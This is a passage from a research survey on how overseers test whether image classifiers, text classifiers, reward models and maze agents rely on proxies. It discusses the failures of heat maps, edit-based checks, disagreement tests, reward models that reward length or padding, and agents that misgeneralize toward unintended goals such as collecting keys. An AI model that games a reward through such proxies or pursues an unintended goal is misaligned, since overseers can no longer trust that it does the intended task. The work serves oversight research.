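| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The ranges overlap for the knees and the dogs. For the dogs, the simplest method scored higher on the normal model (0.76) than on the one that used the tag (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have known whether the model used it. On images without the tag, the maps had no tag to mark, and all the methods did poorly on the blur even when it was present.

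Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate models on the same 5-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model. The table shows the median ratings for a model that relied on an added signal.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
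| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but a 3 is not a rejection, and some normal models also received a 3. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about possible signals and saw concept scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user supplies, so this method also requires the user to name the suspected signal. Both studies are several years old and cover only image classifiers, but newer experiments have strengthened the case against heat maps.

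### Salience instead of reliance

In 2019, researchers found that a heat-map method called layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a classifier of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the model seemed to have learned a shortcut, and the finding became a well-known success for heat maps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even without such a shortcut.

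One experiment used 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures to train three kinds of model. For the first kind, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. For the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and for the third, none did. Only the first kind learned to use the watermark as a shortcut for identifying dogs. Its chance of scoring a dog picture above a cat picture was 0.92 on data similar to its training set, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The second kind stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

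Clark and colleagues then ran all the models on the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. If the maps reflect what a model has learned to use, the watermark should stand out most for the first kind of model. If they reflect novelty, it should stand out only for the third, and if they reflect visual salience, for all three.

The watermark stood out for all three. Without a watermark, its area received about as much importance as the rest of the picture, and with one it received about twice as much. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the model had trained on the 80/20 or the 50/50 data explained only 2 to 3%. Novelty also had some effect, since the watermark received the most importance in models trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which uses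 no model, produced similar maps.

The team also reversed the brightness encoding, so that high values meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now assigned less importance to the area when it had the watermark, instead of more. In a second study, with pictures of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

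Clark and colleagues used one type of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better. But with these methods, a bright spot on a heat map is weak evidence that the model relies on that feature. An overseer can check the spot by applying the same method to a model that can't have learned the feature. If the spot is just as bright there, it is little evidence about the model under audit.

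### Suppressor variables

A heat map can also mislead when it correctly marks a feature that the model uses. A *suppressor variable* contains no information about the target by itself, but it improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give this example:

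x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d

The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and d is independent noise. On its own, x₁ gives a noisy reading of z, and x₂ gives no information about it. The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise, so it is always right.

Most attribution methods give x₂ some importance. Its weight is as large as that of x₁ but has the opposite sign. If d has a variance of 1, independent resampling with squared error gives x₂ a score of 2 and x₁ a score of 4. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many popular methods on a more general version of the problem and found that most assign importance to the suppressor.

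Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a failure. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people use attribution to find out whether a model has learned something wrong. Suppose a disease depends on how far a patient's blood pressure is from what is normal for their age, but age itself isn't associated with the disease. A good model needs age to interpret the blood pressure. A doctor who knows that age doesn't predict the disease might see age highlighted and reject a model that works properly.

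Whether the credit is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If an analyst overwrites x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the output of f changes by the same amount, so the model relies on x₂. If the noise d changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues cite this second fact when they question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all. For an overseer, the credit correctly measures reliance, which matters in practice because the model will output z + d if the sensor for x₂ fails and always returns 0. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and remove x₂, which would make its predictions worse.

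The suppressor x₂ has zero stand-alone importance and positive conditional importance, the reverse of a typical proxy. An overseer with correct labels can therefore tell a suppressor from a proxy by checking whether the highlighted feature predicts the label by itself.

One method that Wilming and colleagues examine scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which avoids crediting suppressors. In the example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. But the method would create a worse problem for an overseer, because it would credit a proxy that the model doesn't use. For the model that outputs C, the covariance between the output and P is 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225.

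### Proxies that are missing from the input

Some mistakes happen because a proxy is absent. If a reward model gives a correct answer a low score because the answer has no bulleted list, highlighting words in the answer cannot show the cause.

Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the corner of training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one of these mistakes, a standard heat map mainly highlighted the sheep.

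Their method, training feature attribution, looks for the cause in the training images instead. It first measures how much learning from a training image would help with the test image:

S = cos(gradient of the loss on the training image, gradient of the loss on the test image)

Each gradient measures how the loss on that image changes with the network's parameters. If S is positive, a small training step on the first image also reduces the loss on the second. The method then calculates how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image, which gives a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heat maps highlighted the square.

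Clark and colleagues' objection could apply here too, because a bright red square is salient. But when Bacha and George put the square in a larger share of the training images, the network relied on it more and the method gave it more importance. The square looked the same, so salience alone would not explain that change.

They also tested the method on a standard set of small photographs. They kept only the 10% of a training image's pixels with the highest scores, took one more training step on that image, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%, so the maps find pixels that affect learning. The method requires training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and someone still has to recognize what the highlighted regions have in common.

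### Putting a name to the pattern

Software can do part of that recognition. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound came with another, such as applause with laughter. Their method silences short segments of a clip to find those that affect the classifier most. Six audio-language models describe these segments, and a text model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips. A concept counts only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio-language models.

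Four of the five classifiers performed worse on clips without the second sound, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter, male speech and (female) speaking. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier was trained on barking dogs with a clock in the background but did not rely on the clock, and the method did not name the clock. This is encouraging because the clock was audible, but it is only one case, and a clock may be harder to hear than laughter.

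Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, go further by testing each candidate on the model. Their main experiment uses the sentence pairs from MNLI, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has four stages:

1. *Proposing.* A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, for example "the second sentence contains a negation".
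2. *Checking the data.* The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that go along with a particular label, first in one part of the data and then again in another.
3. *Screening the model.* The program picks examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the model still predicts the associated label more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern passes. In the running example, these are the long wrong answers.
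4. *Editing.* GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as exploited if the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

The fourth stage is necessary because a pattern can pass the screening even when the model is responding to something else that appears with it. The table shows how many patterns remained after each step for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

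| Step | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed patterns | 625 | 625 |
| After merging duplicates and repairing code | 172 | 172 |
| After statistical tests and ranking | 10 | 10 |
| After screening the model | 10 | 10 |
| After editing | 9 | 6 |

The confirmed patterns include two well-known shortcuts. Removing word overlap between the sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negations lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to train BERT not to rely on its shortcuts, its accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap.

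The pattern most strongly associated with a label pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 10, but it failed the editing test on both models. It probably failed because there were too few examples to reach significance, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions and the reported drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negations. Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the result they cite as evidence is a poor illustration.

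On film reviews, the method found words such as "superb" and "stupid" that predicted the label, but editing them out had almost no effect and none counted as exploited. The authors consider this correct, since the task is about sentiment. But the edits have to preserve the sentiment, so they replace one positive expression with another. The result therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on those particular words, not that it ignores sentiment words in general.

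On a data set of toxic online comments, both models counted as exploiting all ten patterns. Six of the patterns involve words for religion, race or sexual orientation, which a model should not treat as signs of toxicity. The largest effect, about 66 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which a model arguably should treat as signs of toxicity. The edits removed all co-occurring patterns at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the individual pattern.

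Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to human preference data. Length and formatting dominated one category, and apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred answer in the safety category. These features are candidates to check when auditing a reward model, but the experiment did not include one.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test candidate proxies on reward models. They train a language model to suggest why one answer scored higher than another, for example because it restates the user's details. They then add the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes both tests if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The best version of their system passed both tests on only 48% of its suggestions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o on the same reward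 model. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of suggestions would pass. Each test uses a single rewrite, so general polish can help a suggestion pass the first test, but it makes the second harder to pass. From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

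### What a negative result is worth

Only the edits establish that the model relies on a proxy. The other tools help an overseer choose what to edit, and they differ in what the overseer can conclude when a tool finds nothing.

| Tool | What it is good for | What it means if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps of test inputs | Proposing visible candidates | Very little |
| Training feature attribution | Proposing candidates that the test input lacks | Little, since nobody has measured how often it misses a proxy |
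| Recurring descriptions or code patterns | Proposing candidates with names | The tool found no pattern that it could express |
| Edits that add or remove a named feature | Establishing reliance | Changing this feature rarely matters on these inputs |

The audio study allows a rough calculation for the third row. The method named three of four shortcuts and raised no false alarm. If those rates held elsewhere, an overseer who thought a model had a 50% chance of having a shortcut should still put the chance at 20% after a clean result (0.125/(0.125 + 0.5)). The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers chose sounds that have ordinary names. UNMASK can't find proxies that no short line of code captures, such as topic or writing style. In one category of the preference data, none of its 95 candidates survived, and Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the data had no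 surface patterns or only ones that the code could not express. Tools that search inside the network have a similar problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of features, often fail to find spurious correlations on unfamiliar data.

Edits give a more precise negative result. If an overseer removes a feature from 300 randomly chosen inputs and no decision changes, the overseer can be 95% confident that removing it changes fewer than 1% of such decisions. But a test that only removes a feature can miss a model's reliance on it when most decisions are overdetermined, as in the "C or P" model. This may matter for UNMASK, which only removes patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to three patterns that BERT exploits, because removing them had little effect. Yet RoBERTa had met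 the screening criterion for all three, predicting a contradiction more often when the pattern was present and the correct label was something else. Adding the patterns to sentence pairs that lack them would show whether RoBERTa ignores them.

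## Tests in which cue and proxy disagree

Once an overseer has a candidate proxy, the most direct test is to give the model inputs on which the proxy and the intended cue indicate different answers. Researchers often train a model on data in which the two features always coincide, so that either one is enough for a perfect score, and then see which one the model follows on inputs where the features disagree. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) pictures the design as a grid. Training examples lie on the diagonal, where color, shape and size all indicate the same label, and the test examples that show which cue the model follows lie off the diagonal.

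### What the winner shows about reliance

In the running example, the two disagreement inputs are a short correct answer (C = 1, P = 0) and a long wrong one (C = 0, P = 1). Write f(C, P) for the model's output. The test compares the two:

D = f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)

D is 1 for the model that outputs C and −1 for the model that outputs P. To see how D relates to reliance, average the effect of changing each feature over both values of the other:

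reliance on C = ½[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]

reliance on P = ½[f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] + ½[f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D, so the test measures the difference between the two reliances. Adding the two lines gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), which is 1 for any model that is right whenever the features agree. For such a model, the reliance on P is (1 − D)/2, so the disagreement test gives the same information as changing each feature separately.

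| Model | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer | D | Reliance on C | Reliance on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs P | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C or P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C and P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is weakest when a model uses both features. The last four models all have D = 0. Reporting the two outputs separately distinguishes "C or P" from "C and P", but "C or P" still gives the same outputs in this test as a model that always outputs 1, so the overseer also has to include some ordinary inputs.

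Research on image recognition has the same limit. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, often classified these pictures by texture, while people more often classified them by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that forcing a choice between cues shows which one a network follows when they conflict, not how much it depends on each in an ordinary picture. It proposes suppressing one cue at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. By that measure, the networks seemed to depend more on shape.

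Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that if suppressing one cue lowers accuracy more than suppressing another, the first alteration may only have destroyed more information. Blurring a picture removes texture and warping it disrupts shape, but nobody can say how much blur equals how much warping. They therefore measured how well simple image statistics still separated 16 object categories after each alteration, and compared blur with warping at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blur, which suggests that they relied more on texture. But the blur also reduced one of two measures of preserved shape to 0.57, where 1 means no change, so some of the loss may have come from damage to shape.

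### Feature strength in text classifiers

In 2026, a researcher working partly through an automated research system from Redwood Research ran the disagreement test on text at a much larger scale. The researcher defined 37 binary features, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. For each pair of features, the training set contained only two of the four combinations, for example Spanish code and English prose. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, learned to tell these apart and was then tested on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. Running each of the 663 workable pairs with the correlation in both directions gave 1,326 contests.

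The score of a contest is an average of log-odds. Let L₁ be the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to feature A's answer over feature B's on one of the two held-out combinations, and L₂ the same for the other. Then

score(A, B) = (L₁ + L₂)/2

A positive score means that the classifier follows A. The researcher gave each feature a single number, its *strength* s, and found that score(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B) predicts the scores well, much as chess ratings predict the results of games. To check this, they fitted the strengths without one pair and used them to predict that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs when training adjusted the whole model (fine-tuning) and for 96.5% when it adjusted only a linear probe on the model's activations.

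For the probe, a short calculation shows why single numbers work. Suppose A moves a passage's activations by +u or −u from a common baseline, and B moves them by +v or −v. Relative to the baseline, the two training classes then lie at u + v and −(u + v), so the probe points along u + v. A disagreement passage lies at u − v, and its position along the probe's direction is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

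The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more, and the margin is the difference between two numbers, each a property of a single feature. This fits the finding that a feature's strength for probes closely tracks how far it moves the activations. For fine-tuning, strength tracked this movement much less closely, and probing and fine-tuning ranked the features only moderately alike (rank correlation 0.63).

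The language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. One test set emotional tone against lying with a flat-toned passage, false in every sentence, which stated that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The fine-tuned classifier still judged it by tone, at odds of about 270 to 1. An overseer who trains a lie detector on examples in which the lies also sound emotional may get an emotion detector instead.

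Which feature fine-tuning picks up doesn't depend only on strength. Fine-tuning picked up mood when confident, happy passages formed one class and hedged, sad ones the other, but it picked up confidence when the researcher paired confidence with sadness instead. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which of the two it picked up. In close contests between features, about 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, as in the last row of the table above, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model picked up.

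One remedy was to add a third combination to the training set, labeled by the weaker feature. This moved nearly every pair toward that feature and got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the gap in strength was large, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. Another remedy, naming the intended feature in the prompt, helped fine-tuned models but hardly affected probes. It worked even for lying with a model of 27 billion parameters.

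The AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The researcher worries most about the test material, because one language model wrote the passages and another checked their labels. If the checker had missed subtle lies, lying would have looked weaker than it is. The passage about the tides is some evidence against this explanation, since a checker could hardly have missed those lies.

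A feature's strength describes how much a training method tends to favor it over another feature when the two coincide perfectly. It gives an overseer a reason to suspect a particular proxy before training, but the overseer still needs to test each finished model.

### Levels that separate two goals

For an agent, the counterpart of a disagreement input is a level in which two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the true one, and *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the unintended goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. A maze with the cheese in the corner doesn't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere do.

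The paper proves that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere, even if some training levels are distinguishing. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. Such a policy does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. Real training stops somewhere within a small distance ε of the best return, so it may stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε.

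The proposed remedy is to train the policy against an adversary that picks the levels, looking for ones where the policy's *regret* is high. Regret on a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the policy's return. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable maximum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, whichever levels it meets after training.

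The team tested both kinds of training in three small mazes, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before agents pursued the true goal.

| Task | True goal | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
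| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return for each one, was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. Without that information, the adversary has to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. In the distinguishing levels of keys and chests, which have few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated its regret and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

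This approach finds disagreement levels without anyone having to name the proxy, which none of the edit-based tests can do. But it works only if the adversary can reach distinguishing levels, either in the training distribution or through its edits, and the reward is correct on those levels. If the reward came from a reward model that favors length, a long wrong answer would show no regret.

### A policy that can be read

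DistShift is a small grid world in which an agent has to get around lava to reach a goal square. The goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training decision tree policies, and uses it on this task. The tree solved the training level every time, but when the researchers read its branches, they found no rule for finding the goal. It had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall.

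They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. Neural policies failed in the same way, but their weights did not reveal the problem beforehand. When they retrained with random positions, the new tree identified the goal and moved the agent into it.

The researchers learned from reading the tree which features to separate in the test. This worked because the tree was the policy itself. The more common approach is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but that tree may differ from the network it is meant to explain. Policies that are readable trees perform worse than neural networks on harder tasks. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's tree scored −57 and a neural network scored 241.

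### Color, shape and the random seed

An overseer can also misread a disagreement test by having the wrong names for the features. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. The natural conclusion was that the agent had learned color and ignored shape.

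Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The agent sees a shrunken picture, and shrinking made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained more than 1,000 agents. They also found that an agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs already counts as a full preference.

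In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, however, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. They split because computers store yellow as a combination of the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as a yellow one, and a pure red line doesn't appear. Much of the agents' behaviour depended on a single channel, which neither of the researchers' categories, "color" and "shape", describes.

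The channel doesn't explain everything. Across 100 agents trained on plain black backgrounds, the preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in the original choice. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned shape. In another experiment, the team trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A disagreement test therefore describes only the agent tested, and a developer who retrains it with the same code has to test the new agent.

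Agents can still show regular patterns within one setting. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on objects with various colors and shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some it had never seen. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Here shape mattered more than color. Many of the agents had trained on two goals in sequence, and they still favored features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new features. An overseer who looks for proxies only in the latest training stage may miss some learned in an earlier one.

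### An agent with no single winner

When the cue and the proxy disagree, some agents follow the cue on some inputs and the proxy on others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. They placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes.

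The agent's choice depended on the maze, though that average alone would also fit an agent that chose at random each time. A model that used only three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length. This makes sense given the training, where an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, but one that headed for the corner and turned toward any cheese nearby would have done well.

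Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that track where the cheese is. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting a single activation to a high value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese drew it more effectively, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

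In a similar study of agents whose training left the goal open, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was often inexplicable. For such agents, an overseer should report results separately for each kind of input on which cue and proxy disagree, because an agent with a 71% overall success rate could still fail in every maze where the cheese is far away.

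### From reliance to a learned goal

Knowing which inputs change an agent's actions isn't enough to know its goal, partly because the agent may have learned a habit that doesn't depend on any input. "Move right", the best description of the CoinRun agent, is a habit of this kind. A policy that only moved right would have zero reliance on the coin, the wall and everything else, so a search for a proxy with high reliance would find nothing. An overseer could still detect the problem by moving the intended cue and seeing that the policy's actions don't change, and should therefore measure reliance on the intended cue as well as on the suspected proxies.

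A test must also distinguish an agent that seeks something for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. In the original keys-and-chests experiment, a maze agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have relied on the keys' positions just as heavily in training. The two agents behave differently only when a key has no use, so the overseer has to test reliance on the key in that situation.

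*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a small grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. When there were two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected if the key had made no difference.

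The useless key could have attracted the model for two reasons. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have treated the key as something it would need. Or training may have left it with a tendency to collect keys whether or not they help. The first explanation is a mistaken belief and the second is a different goal, but both can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one agent is built to choose correct answers but treats length as perfect evidence of correctness, and another is built to choose long answers. Both choose the long answer for every combination of C and P, so the overseer can't tell them apart from their outputs alone.

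Theoretical work supports the general point. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous if two goals lead to the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere, and shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on how precisely its behaviour in a new environment can be predicted from its past behaviour.

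Correcting the belief can separate the two explanations. If the overseer shows both agents that many long answers are wrong, only the first should change its choices, provided it can use the information. The distinction also affects how to fix the problem, since information can correct a mistaken belief, but an agent with a different goal needs more training. Many of the small agents in these experiments can't learn anything new once training ends. For them the distinction may not matter in practice, because both explanations predict the same actions in every level.

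Evidence from inside the network can help, but it has the same ambiguity. When Mini and colleagues changed one activation and the agent went somewhere else, they may have changed where the network represents the cheese without changing its tendency to approach cheese. Arghal and colleagues tried to account for beliefs by decoding a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations and checking whether the model's moves made sense given that map. They broadly did, so if the model uses the decoded map, some moves that look wrong on the real grid may follow from errors in the map.

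### Are these systems too simple?

Nearly all the agents in this literature are small networks in toy worlds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this limits what we can conclude from the examples. A simple agent trained on keys and chests may come to collect keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text about nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and narrower as training covers more situations.

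Some of the evidence supports this. In the text experiment, the larger model was better at learning a weak feature when the prompt named it. GPT-OSS-20B was also only mildly drawn to useless keys, since it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without a door. And Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that misaligned systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and no maze experiment establishes that claim.

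But GPT-4o's reply only describes what it would do, and models' explanations of their answers often omit what influenced them. A better test is to put a language model in the maze. Even with instructions that explained the key and the door, GPT-OSS-20B went for a key it didn't need in about one run in six. The text classifiers also started from a pretrained language model, and they followed tone or language instead of truth because the training data never separated either one from truth.

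Broad training helps a model distinguish features that vary independently in the data. If long answers are nearly always the better ones, adding more such data on new subjects doesn't separate length from quality. Thorstad accepts that some misgeneralization will occur and escape detection. Even an overseer who doesn't expect a catastrophe may want to know whether a particular model has picked up a particular proxy. That can't be determined from the model's size or general knowledge without a test on inputs where the proxy and the intended cue disagree.
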